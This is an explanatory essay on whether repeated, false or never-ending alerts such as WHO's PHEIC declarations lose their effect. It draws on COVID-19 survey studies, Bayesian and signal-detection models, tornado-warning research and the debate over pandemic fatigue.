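Guo and colleagues studied COVID-19 using interviews with 44,775 people in 40 countries between 2017 and 2020. Of those interviewed before 2020, 59.1% had confidence in WHO, compared with 75.5% of those interviewed during 2020. On these raw figures, confidence in WHO had not collapsed by the time COVID-19 arrived, more than ten years after the H1N1 declaration.

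The researchers nevertheless conclude that the pandemic harmed confidence in WHO, because confidence was lower in countries with more COVID-19. They compared the change over time between more and less affected countries, and found that each standard deviation of extra incidence was associated with a 46% fall in the odds of having confidence in WHO. This estimate is shaky because the people interviewed before and during the pandemic were quite different, with 70% of the first group living in towns and cities but 48% of the second. The measure of incidence also covered all of 2020, so for people interviewed early in the year it included many infections that had not happened yet. Even if the result is right, it shows the effect of living through a severe pandemic and is only weak evidence about the effect of past declarations.

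Trust in WHO is also only part of what makes governments act. In 2014, only four years after the H1N1 inquiries, some governments responded to a declaration with large deployments to West Africa. In 2026 the United States, Britain, Germany and the Gates Foundation quickly pledged help against Ebola. By 28 May, however, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention was alleging that pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week, according to Think Global Health. Donors may already have been losing interest, but foreign aid budgets had also fallen sharply, and the figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

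### The "lost month" of February 2020

WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020. It called the PHEIC its "loudest possible" alarm and asked countries to find and isolate cases, trace contacts and promote social distancing. Many governments waited to see what would happen. Within about a month the virus had spread to more than thirty countries.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up to review the COVID-19 pandemic, called February 2020 "a lost month". It blamed an alert system too slow for a fast-moving virus, and governments that hesitated after the alert. *Psychological and behavioral responses to the declaration of COVID-19 as a pandemic* (Liu, Mukhopadhyay and Yeung, 2022) describes the panel's findings.

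The COVID-19 declaration is the clearest case of recipients failing to act on a PHEIC, and earlier declarations might seem to explain the failure. H1N1 had turned out milder than many people feared. Polio had been an emergency for almost six years, and the Ebola emergency in eastern Congo was still open. An official who had seen five previous declarations pass without much effect at home might reasonably have expected the sixth to be similar.

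No direct evidence shows that officials reasoned this way. They had other reasons to wait. Strong measures were expensive and unpopular, few countries outside China had many known cases, and nobody yet knew how easily the virus would spread elsewhere. Governments could have trusted WHO completely and still hoped the outbreak would stay in Asia.

The label itself may also have been part of the problem. Joanne Liu, who had pressed Chan to act in 2014 and later served on the Independent Panel, said that the term PHEIC was less "sexy" than an emotive word like "pandemic", and that officials had chosen it partly to avoid causing panic. Such a term may fail to alarm people even the first time they hear it, which would be a weakness in the original design rather than an effect of repeated use.

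### The reaction to the word "pandemic"

On 11 March 2020, 41 days after declaring the emergency, WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal effect because the IHR did not yet define a pandemic emergency. Tedros said it was "not a word to use lightly or carelessly", since misusing it could cause unreasonable fear or make people give up the fight. Many governments took full-scale measures over the following days.

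Liu, Mukhopadhyay and Yeung were already surveying people in Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States when the announcement came. They questioned 3,032 people between 8 and 18 March, about three-quarters of them before the announcement and the rest afterwards. The two groups contained different people, so the researchers compared group averages rather than changes in individuals. Participants reported which of eight precautions they were taking and which of ten types of product they had stockpiled, and completed a standard questionnaire on anxiety.

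| Measure, before and after 11 March | Hong Kong | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a social distance | 78.2% to 76.7% | 62.4% to 68.8% | 53.6% to 71.7% |
| Average precautions taken, out of 8 | 5.52 to 5.55 | 4.01 to 4.38 | 3.56 to 3.86 |
| Average product types stockpiled, out of 10 | 3.22 to 3.90 | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.92 to 2.78 |
| Moderately to severely anxious | 20.2% to 24.1% | 16.1% to 17.5% | 19.4% to 32.9% |

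Americans changed the most. Many more of them kept their distance from others, and the share with moderate to severe anxiety rose by more than two-thirds. In Singapore, people took more precautions without becoming significantly more anxious. In Hong Kong, precautions barely changed, probably because they were already common. Schools there had closed and many people had worked from home since late January. Liu and colleagues suggest that an announcement changes behaviour most when it contradicts what people expect, and people in Hong Kong already expected a serious outbreak.

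Some of the reaction was misdirected. Across the three places, the share of people who held their breath each morning as a supposed test for the virus rose from 12.6% to 16%. On average, people also got no better at picking WHO's four recommended precautions from the list of eight. They seem to have learned from the announcement that the danger was serious, but not much about what to do.

It is hard to know how much of this the word itself caused. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, in the middle of the survey, and only 173 of the American participants answered after WHO's announcement. Liu and colleagues point to Singapore, where schools stayed open and there was no such declaration. But social distancing increased much less there, and the increase only just reached statistical significance. People in Singapore could also read about the growing outbreaks in other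 countries. Liu and colleagues also cite a separate analysis, which found that Google searches for information about COVID-19 rose by more than 20% worldwide after the announcement, but it is also hard to know how much of that rise the word caused.

The results still count against the idea that the H1N1 affair had destroyed WHO's credibility. Critics had accused WHO of misusing the word "pandemic", so if its credibility had been destroyed, that should have been the least effective word it could use. Yet people did not take fewer precautions after the announcement in Hong Kong, Singapore or the United States, all of which had been through the 2009 pandemic.

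This does not rule out that the PHEIC itself had lost some of its effect. People may have learned to ignore the formal status while still reacting to a more familiar word. To test that, researchers would have needed a similar survey around 30 January, asking whether people had heard of the declaration and what they thought it meant. They would also have needed to question health ministries, because the March survey covered only the public and the lost month was mainly a failure by governments.

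Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies programme, said in 2022 that the world had "listened to the wrong alarm" and should have acted on the January declaration. His complaint is equally consistent with people having grown tired of declarations and with their never having learned what a PHEIC was. Making fewer declarations would not help in the second case.

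## How does an alert lose information when it is repeated or never switched off?

An alert is informative only if it is more likely to be in force when the danger is high than when it is low. False alarms make it less informative, and an alert that is never switched off carries no information about the current danger, even if everyone trusts the officials in charge. False alarms also give people a good reason to trust those officials less. Officials may still keep renewing an alert because they can expect much more blame for ending it too early than for leaving it on.

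WHO's own history could not separate these problems. Simple models can, because each problem should leave different traces in the data.

### What people learn from an alert

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate of a risk. Suppose a severe event occurs in 2% of months, and officials have an alert in force in 90% of the months when it does. They also raise a false alarm in 10% of quiet months. The chance of an event in a month with an alert is then:

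(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 16%

Over 1,000 months, there would be alerts in 18 of the 20 months with an event and in 98 of the 980 months without one. Only 18 of the 116 alerts would be correct.

Someone who hears the alert should therefore think the event nearly eight times as likely as usual, but still unlikely. Officials raise a false alarm in only one quiet month in ten, but quiet months are so much more common than events that 84% of alerts are false. This share is called the false alarm ratio.

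If officials could cut false alarms to 1% of quiet months and still catch 90% of events, the chance of an event during an alert month would rise to about 65%. If they left the alert on for all 1,000 months, with 20 events, that chance would be 2%, which people already knew. People would also lose the reassurance of a month without an alert, when the risk in the original example is only about 0.2%.

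In this example, the alert loses information because of when officials use it. Nobody distrusts the officials or has grown tired of them, so a campaign to rebuild trust would not bring the information back.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, analysed the same problem in banking, where governments require banks to report suspicious transactions. In his model, a bank sees an imperfect sign of whether a transfer is legal or money laundering. If 2% of transfers are illegal and the signs are right 90% of the time, his formula gives a transfer reported as suspicious the same 16% chance of being illegal. If the bank reports every transfer, the chance stays at 2% and investigators learn nothing from the reports. The result depends on reports being too short to convey how suspicious the bank is. A PHEIC also can't convey degrees of concern, because it is either in force or not.

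### Fewer false alarms mean more missed events

The improvement from 16% to 65% depends on the assumption that officials can avoid false alarms without missing more events. They usually need better evidence to do that. Signal detection theory explains why. Evidence of danger varies in strength, and a quiet month can look as threatening as a dangerous one, so officials have to choose how strong the evidence must be before they raise the alert. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that because of this overlap, a decision-maker cannot reduce missed events without causing more false alarms.

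The size of the trade-off depends on how much the evidence in months with an event overlaps with the evidence in months without one. If the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both kinds of month, raising the threshold in the original example until false alarms fall to 1% means officials will catch only 59% of events.

| How officials use the alert | Event months with an alert | Quiet months with an alert | Chance of an event during an alert | Chance of an event without one |
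|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 10% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Stricter threshold, same evidence | 59% | 1% | 55% | 0.8% |
| Better evidence | 90% | 1% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Left on in half of quiet months | 90% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Always on | 100% | 100% | 2% | No such months |

Over 1,000 months, the stricter threshold avoids about 88 false alarms but misses six more events. It is better than the original only if a missed event does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a severe pandemic could do far more harm than that, and officials should then accept many false alarms.

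A precaution that prevents the whole loss is worth taking when the chance of the event is greater than the resources the precaution uses divided by the loss. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of an animal that hears a noise and can either spend 100 calories fleeing or risk losing 10,000 to a lion. It should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of its escapes will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises right at the threshold. The other noises that make it flee are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. Even so, a high false alarm ratio can result from sensible caution.

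In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) applied the rule to Aesop's villagers. They priced an hour of work by six villagers at $60 and three lost sheep at $600, so the boy should have cried wolf whenever the chance of a wolf was above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then have been false, but the villagers stopped coming long before that.

Roulston and Smith then asked what a forecaster should do if false alarms make people less willing to respond. In their simplest model, the share of people who comply equals the forecaster's threshold, so 30% comply if the forecaster warns whenever the chance of the event is above 30%, and nobody complies if the forecaster always warns. If precautions cost almost nothing and forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the benefit of a threshold *t* is proportional to *t* × (1 − *t*²), which is highest at 58%. With a lower threshold,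 too few people comply, and with a higher one, too many events come without a warning.

This seems to support reserving alerts for near-certain dangers, although the benefit is small in the cases most like a pandemic. When strong evidence is common and people are only slightly put off by false alarms, a higher threshold for issuing alerts can cut expected costs by more than half. When strong evidence is rare and people are strongly put off by them, the reduction is below 5%, because forecasters are hardly ever sure enough to persuade people. Roulston and Smith chose their compliance formula for illustration and say the real relationship is poorly understood.

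### How false alarms reduce trust

The recipients in the first example knew exactly how often officials were right. Real recipients have to estimate this from experience.

A health ministry's experience with a sender might be equivalent to ten warnings, eight of them correct. The ministry can reasonably estimate the sender's reliability at 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. If the next five warnings are all false, the estimate falls to 8 ÷ 15, or 53%. This is a standard Bayesian way to estimate a proportion, and a ministry that still assumed 80% would be ignoring the five false warnings.

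The estimate falls more slowly if the ministry has seen more warnings. With 80 good warnings in 100, five false ones would reduce it only to 76%, so early mistakes do more damage to trust in a new alert system. Trust also takes longer to rebuild than to lose. If the estimate fell to 53%, the sender would need 20 good warnings in a row to bring it back to 80%.

People should sometimes keep acting on warnings they trust less. If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the ministry should still take it at 53% and give up only after more than 70 false warnings in a row. If the precaution costs 60% of the loss, it should stop after the fourth false warning. Rational discounting should therefore do the most damage where the response is expensive, as with closing schools or stopping travel.

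All this assumes that recipients can recognise a false warning. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers find no wolf and call the boy an alarmist, although he had put the chance at only 5%. They should instead check whether wolves follow about one in 20 of his warnings, but that takes a long record, and WHO has made only nine declarations.

A warning that works may also look like a false alarm. *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018) models terrorists who may postpone an attack when the public is on guard. People then see no attack and pay less attention to the next warning. Health officials face a similar problem if an early response stops an outbreak.

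Trust may also depend on more than how often past warnings were right. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) treats trust as something the sender builds up or uses up by choosing what to report. This may better describe what happened after H1N1, when critics attacked WHO's openness as well as its accuracy.

### Why habituation is different

Habituation does not require judging whether past warnings were true. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) describes it in single-celled organisms and plants. The sensitive plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when touched, but after repeated touches it reopens them, which lets it keep photosynthesising in the rain.

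A habituated response usually recovers, at least partly, after a break, and it tends to return when the stimulus changes. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* calls the return after a change a "litmus test" and reports an experiment with rats that had learned to switch on a light at the front of their chamber. They responded less and less during the first half of an hour-long session. When the experimenters moved the light to the back, the rats responded more than they had at baseline, so tiredness alone did not explain the earlier decline.

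Discounting and habituation can both be rational. In Gershman's model, an organism uses Bayes' rule to infer from repeated weak signals that its surroundings are safe, and the result looks like habituation. The two differ in what the recipient learns. A person who discounts a warning has learned something about the sender's accuracy, while a habituated person has become used to a particular stimulus. A new siren might therefore get a habituated person to respond again, but it gives no reason to trust a sender with a poor record.

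It is unclear how far this applies to WHO's main audience. A ministry that assigns someone to read every declaration may not habituate the way a rat or a plant does, although the person who reads them might still become less responsive.

### Why officials keep renewing an alert

The calculation in Nesse's lion example can also be applied to officials reviewing an alert, with blame in place of calories. They might expect 100 units of blame if they end the alert and the danger returns, and 1 unit for renewing it. If the chance of a resurgence is *p*, ending the alert brings them 100*p* units of blame on average, so they will end it only if *p* is below 1%.

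Officials who think mainly about blame may renew an alert when the risk is too low to justify it for everyone else. If ending the alert too early did only 20 times as much harm as renewing it, it would be best to end it at any risk below 5%, but these officials would still renew it at risks between 1% and 5%. The long series of polio renewals fits this model, but it also fits a committee that sincerely thought the risk was higher.

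The result depends on how far ahead officials look. If they expected to face the same choice at 40 reviews, they would compare a loss of 40 units from renewing every time with an expected loss of 100*p* from ending the alert now, and would end it at any risk below 40%. Three-month extensions make it easy to consider only the next extension.

Once people understand these incentives, they can also learn little from a renewal except that officials put the risk at 1% or more. Ending the alert would be much stronger evidence that the danger had passed, so officials have some reason to fear that it would reassure people too much.

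Takáts published the closest model of this incentive. Governments fine banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers, so large fines lead banks to report transfers they hardly suspect. In the United States, fines rose and banks filed more reports, but prosecutions fell while estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. This fits the model, although prosecutions can fall for other reasons.

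Italian data point the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, and the increase was not limited to poor-quality reports. Pressure may make banks look harder for crime as well as report more defensively.

Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative and the bank does not bear that loss. Officials who renew an alert may likewise ignore its effect on other alerts. But raising the cost of issuing alerts might not reduce their number, since in Bakshi and Pinker's model a higher cost can lead to more frequent warnings.

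Fear of blame may discourage people from issuing an alert in the first place. Ten studies with 5,342 participants in *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when nobody else was warning or the evidence was speculative. The studies did not cover renewals, but if officials also fear blame for ending an alert too early, they will tend to start alerts late and keep them going too long.

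### Warnings from an agency with a reputation to protect

Alizamir, De Véricourt and Wang (2020) argue in *COVID-19* that an agency that depends on its credibility, as WHO does, may distort its warnings to protect its future influence. In their model, *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, an agency receives early information about successive threats and decides each time whether to warn. The agency's reputation is the recipient's belief in the accuracy of that information.

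An agency with a low reputation plays threats down, and does so more as its reputation improves. One with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates them, more often as its reputation worsens. Only an agency with a moderate reputation always reveals what it knows. On this account, some false alarms and missed warnings are deliberate attempts to preserve future influence, so they don't necessarily show incompetence.

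If the H1N1 affair left WHO with a low reputation, the model could explain why WHO hesitated over Ebola in 2014. But the reasons given in the leaked messages from 2014 were different, and nobody has measured WHO's reputation precisely enough to say which part of the model applies. De Véricourt accepts in *Warning against a pandemic* that only careful statistical studies could confirm or refute the findings.

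The calculation changes if the danger comes from an opponent who can wait. Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, model an attacker who delays to make the expert's warnings look false. This increases warning fatigue, but it also makes the expert less tempted to exaggerate, and both the expert and the people being warned can be better off. Bakshi and Pinker find that the prospect of false alarms can lead to long periods of continuous warning even without political motives or incompetence. These results apply to terrorism and cyberattacks, but they do not justify a permanent alert for polio, because a virus cannot wait for WHO to lose credibility.

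### What a permanent alert can still do

An alert may still have legal force even if it gives no information about the current risk. According to *Permanent Emergency*, Israel has regularly extended its state of emergency since 1948, partly because some government directives depend on it. Israelis learn little about the present danger from another extension, but it keeps those directives in force. The example also suggests a reason for renewal other than blame, which is that an emergency becomes harder to end once other rules depend on it.

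Alerts can also help people coordinate. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, study panics, such as bank runs, that can bring down a sound institution. If people know that a prompt alert will come before any disaster, they have good reason to wait for it, and the panic never starts. But this works only if the absence of an alert is informative, so it is an argument against leaving one on permanently. A permanent label can at most coordinate people more loosely, for example by giving governments and donors a shared reason to meet.

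Detailed reports can supply the information that the label lacks, but people who see only the label still miss it. Someone who reads WHO's polio statements can learn which countries have new detections even though the emergency status never changes. In a laboratory game, Bolton and Katok (2018, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*) found that forecasts combining a recommendation with a probability kept most of the advantages of each.

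### How data could test these explanations

A decline in response to alerts is not enough to identify its cause. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* reports a decline that could come from discounting, habituation or a loss of information in the alerts. Researchers could separate discounting from habituation by changing one feature of the alerts at a time.

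| Change | If people are discounting | If people are habituated |
|---|---|---|
| Many alerts in a row prove accurate | Response holds steady or rises | Response falls |
| Officials explain convincingly why an alarm was false | Response falls less | The explanation makes little difference |
| The same sender uses a new sound or format | Response stays low | Response recovers |
| The sender issues no alerts for a long time | Response stays low | Response recovers at least partly |
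| A more reliable sender uses the same sound or format | Response recovers | Response stays low |

Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. For the second row, this evidence favours discounting, at least for single false alarms.

Researchers could test for signal decay separately by asking two groups to forecast the risk over the next three months and telling only one of them that officials had renewed the alert. Both groups should do equally well if the renewal contains no information, so consistently better forecasts from the group that knew about it would show that the alert was still informative despite its length.

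To test the renewal model, officials would have to record, before each decision, their estimate of the chance of a resurgence. If they regularly ended alerts at a risk of 5% or 10%, the assumption that they expect 100 times as much blame for ending too early would be wrong. If they kept renewing at risks well below 1%, they must either fear even more blame than the model assumes or have another reason to renew, such as laws that depend on the emergency.

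## Do people stop responding to repeated or false warnings?

In laboratory experiments, people respond less to a source whose warnings often prove false. The evidence from real warnings is mixed, and two surveys about tornadoes reached opposite results. There is less evidence that people tire of justified warnings, because the number of warnings and the share of false ones have usually changed together. Hardly anyone has studied warnings that stay in effect for years.

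### False alarms in the laboratory

Later research builds on experiments that Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, published in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened participants with a painful shock and then cancelled it. Each false alarm made the warning less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Breznitz studied both participants' fear and what they did to protect themselves, since people may stop fearing a warning and still act on it.

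In one version, Breznitz gave three warnings over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. If people behave the same way in real emergencies, a warning's initial credibility matters more than later reminders.

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students two tasks and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms they expected, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of them.

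Answering alarms only as often as they are true is usually a poor strategy. If a 25% chance of being true makes an alarm worth answering, people should answer every one; otherwise, they should answer none. Students who answered a quarter of the alarms without being able to tell which were true would have missed three-quarters of the real ones. Only about 10% of students took an all-or-nothing approach. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly affected how students responded.

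In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used a task closer to real warnings. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), 354 psychology students played the role of a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a day, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised some students when to salt, and the researchers varied how often that advice proved unnecessary.

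At the normal setting, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. When the researchers raised this to 38 of 56 (68%), students trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and earned less money, though the effect was moderate. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly did not significantly improve compliance or decisions, and a very low rate led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more than reducing false alarms did.

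Researchers have cited this experiment on both sides of the dispute. LeClerc and Joslyn saw the effect of the higher false-alarm rate as the first significant cry-wolf effect they knew of in a controlled experiment on weather decisions. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, list the same experiment among studies that suggest no effect, because fewer false alarms did not help. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither separates the effect of false alarms from that of repetition. The students who had nine more false alarms also received 11 more recommendations, so they may have grown tired of the advice as well as doubting it.

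Two more experiments found that false alarms did harm. In an online game by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, described in Nautilus, players used points to buy protection against extreme seasons. They bought less when forecasts often gave false alarms than when forecasts were more accurate. When forecasts often missed extreme seasons, players bought more protection whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer trusted a forecast of safety. In *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers who had experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds of a forecasting game and were willing to pay less for a real forecast service.

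### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a good test outside the laboratory because false alarms are common and vary in frequency from place to place. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. By that standard, about three-quarters of its tornado warnings are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false alarm ratio. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths rose by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, other things being equal. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

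They also found that false alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did. They inferred that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

These are large effects, but the study did not measure how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can adjust only for the differences it includes. Still, a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, had "no doubt" that the false alarms killed people in 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

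For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone about how they responded to 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, finishing within a month of each event. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over about three years.

People were less likely to act in counties where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. For each extra 10 percentage points in that share, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, enough to reduce the proportion of people acting from 50% to about 45%. The odds of taking shelter were about 39% lower. Lacking a family emergency plan also reduced the odds of acting, by the same amount as a 38-point increase in the share of false alarms.

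People did not seem to know how often their local warnings were false. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. These ratings did not predict whether people took action. People may have learned from experience to respond less without estimating how often warnings were false, or the counties may have differed in some way the researchers did not measure.

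The second explanation is a serious possibility, because the 804 people lived in only 17 counties, so the study compared only 17 false alarm ratios. The storms in those counties also ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes. Only 11% of the people sampled completed an interview, and older people and women were overrepresented. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged "significant caution".

In 2016, Lim and colleagues ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern US states. Neither the false alarm ratio in a respondent's county nor the number of warnings the county had received over five years predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert.

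Their participants also underestimated the false alarm ratio, putting it at 39% on average when it was about 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, but so were those who thought alerts were more accurate. Some people may give high answers to any question about tornadoes, which could explain this odd result.

When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% of participants said it would make them more likely to listen to later warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings. Many reported feeling relieved and grateful when a tornado did not come, which may help explain why false alarms do not always cause resentment. Participants were predicting their own behavior, and they may act differently in a storm.

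### Why the tornado studies disagree

The two surveys asked similar questions, but in different places and at different times.

| | Interviews, 2008–2010 | Online surveys, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 17 counties in several regions | 12 southeastern states |
| Event people described | A warning or tornado within the past month | A past tornado |
| County false alarm ratio | Above 50% in most areas | 87–88% on average |
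| Change in the odds of acting for 10 extra points | 18% lower | 3–6% higher, not statistically significant |

One possible explanation is that false alarm ratios varied too little in the Southeast. About 30% of the participants in 2016 lived in counties where every warning had been false, so the surveys mostly compared high ratios with very high ones. However, this cannot fully explain the result. Judging by the standard errors, the 2016 surveys are compatible with a fall of at most about 6% in the odds for every 10-point rise in the ratio, a third of what the earlier interviews found. The two results would be easier to reconcile if people stopped reacting to further false alarms once nearly all warnings were false.

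The surveys also differed in what they counted as action. The 2016 survey included collecting supplies as well as going to a safe place. In the earlier interviews, false alarms reduced sheltering much more than they reduced protective action in general. People in places with many false alarms may still respond to a warning, but by doing something easier than taking shelter. That could increase casualties even if the share of people who act hardly changes, although neither survey tested this.

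Memory could also matter, since people recalling a tornado from long ago may report what they think they should have done. The earlier interviews also took place before phone alerts and social media were widespread. By 2016 people could check a warning more easily, so they might have relied less on the siren's reputation.

The wider literature is divided too. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models flood warnings, calls the existence of the cry-wolf effect "still debatable". Many older studies of hurricanes and floods found no effect, while some newer ones linked false alarms to lower trust in forecasters and weaker intentions to respond. The tornado evidence as a whole suggests that false alarms probably reduce sheltering somewhat, but nobody has established by how much.

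Lim and colleagues say that forecasters who are unsure should issue the warning. But if Simmons and Sutter are right, the extra false alarms would cause about as many deaths as the extra warnings would prevent.

### Sirens, phones and hospital monitors

Carnation, a Washington State town of just over 2,000 people below a 200-foot dam, offers an unusual chance to compare the effects of repetition and false alarms. Nautilus reports that for as long as residents could remember, the dam's siren had sounded every Wednesday at noon, followed by a message that it was a test.

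On a Tuesday in July 2020, workers set off a dam's warning siren by mistake, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. So many people tried to leave that traffic jammed the roads. The many earlier tests had not weakened their response, probably because they had learned to ignore the siren only at noon on Wednesdays, when it was tested.

Seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident who had expected to die in 2020 said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. Nobody counted how many people left each time, but the order of events fits the cry-wolf effect better than habituation, because people still responded after years of harmless tests and stopped after a few false alarms. Reactions varied, though, and the director of the town's senior centre said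 the alarms had left it better prepared.

A false alarm can make people doubt the correction. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. Some people did not know whether to believe the official tweets saying there was no missile. Anxiety in Twitter posts rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear, and some people remained more anxious for at least two days, according to UCI News. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time.

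People can turn off many phone alerts, so some warnings may not reach them at all. US authorities sent more than 84,000 phone alerts in the system's first ten years. *Tale of Seven Alerts* (2021) advises against frequent repetition because people may get used to the alerts or stop taking in the message. This precaution is reasonable, but it is based on earlier research into warnings and does not establish how many alerts are too many.

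The problem is most concentrated in hospitals. Monitors in intensive care units sound repeatedly during a shift, and false alarms can lead to "alarm fatigue" among nurses, which puts patients at risk. The term covers both discounting and habituation. If a hospital removes needless alarms, nurses hear fewer alarms and a larger share of them are real, so a faster response afterwards would not show which change had helped. Participants in Bliss's experiment, like nurses, had other work to do, and their response followed the reliability of the alarms. But they were students in a laboratory who did not hear the same monitor for years, so the experiment provides little evidence about long-term habituation.

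### The dispute over pandemic fatigue

The COVID-19 PHEIC lasted more than three years, and people had to keep up precautions for much of that time. Governments worried early on that people would tire of them. But COVID-19 may not be the best test of a long emergency, because researchers have not agreed on what pandemic fatigue is, as White, Ishizumi and colleagues (2024) show in *Expressions of pandemic fatigue on digital platforms*.

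In 2020 WHO's European office defined pandemic fatigue as a loss of motivation to take precautions and look for information, along with complacency, alienation and hopelessness. Other researchers used the term for falling compliance with health advice. A study of health workers in the Philippines measured it with a questionnaire on worry, distress and headaches, and an Israeli study inferred it from attitudes to vaccination.

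The conclusion depends on how fatigue is defined. If it means falling compliance, a fall in compliance is not evidence that fatigue caused it. If it means a feeling, researchers still have to show that people who have the feeling take fewer precautions. A poll at the end of 2021 found that 60% of Americans felt "worn out" by COVID-19, but many people keep doing things that wear them out, so the poll does not show that these people took fewer precautions.

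Some precautions also declined while others increased. Petherick and colleagues (2021) found in surveys from 14 countries that people kept their distance less as 2020 went on but wore masks more. General weariness should have reduced both. A difference in burden explains the pattern better, because wearing a mask is a small nuisance, while staying away from work, friends and family is expensive and lonely.

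The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury, among others, have objected to the term "fatigue" on similar grounds. They argue that compliance often stayed high, and that where it fell, people may have been unable to afford it. If they are right, governments would do better to offer sick pay or practical help than to look for more striking messages.

Still, the burden of a precaution is hard to separate from fatigue over a long period. Someone may manage to live on savings or avoid relatives for a month but not for a year. The precaution becomes harder to keep up because it has lasted so long, even if the person takes the danger as seriously as before. Whether to call that fatigue is partly a matter of definition, but it differs from no longer noticing a warning.

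White and colleagues looked for fatigue in nearly 1.5 million English-language online posts, which they collected using 483 search terms. The posts dated from 23 June to 21 September 2022, and the first mpox declaration came on 23 July. Some people answered news of the declaration with "Yawn". Others complained of too many emergencies at once or argued that hunger and heart disease killed more people.

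The number of posts per week rose from about 97,000 in the first week to a peak of nearly 150,000 in the week beginning 14 July. It stayed at about 142,000 for two weeks, then dropped below 100,000 in the week beginning 11 August. The researchers point out that the number rose around the time of the declaration, but the peak week ended before the declaration, so the declaration cannot have caused the peak. It may have helped keep the number high. News about the growing outbreak, or about COVID-19, could have caused the earlier rise.

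The study is good evidence that some people expressed weariness with emergencies and connected one emergency with another. It cannot show how common this was, because the researchers examined only about 1% of the posts and favoured those that attracted the most reactions. They also did not measure whether the people who wrote the posts ignored health advice.

Most COVID-19 research is also about restrictions, which national governments imposed and changed many times. A person could be tired of lockdowns without ever having heard of a PHEIC, so even clear evidence of pandemic fatigue would be only indirect evidence of declaration fatigue.

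### False, repeated or permanent?

False alarms are the best supported of the three possible causes. Experiments with shocks, workplace alarms, icy roads and seasonal forecasts all found that people trust or follow unreliable warnings less. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in real emergencies, where people can look outside, call a neighbour or decide to shelter anyway because it takes little effort.

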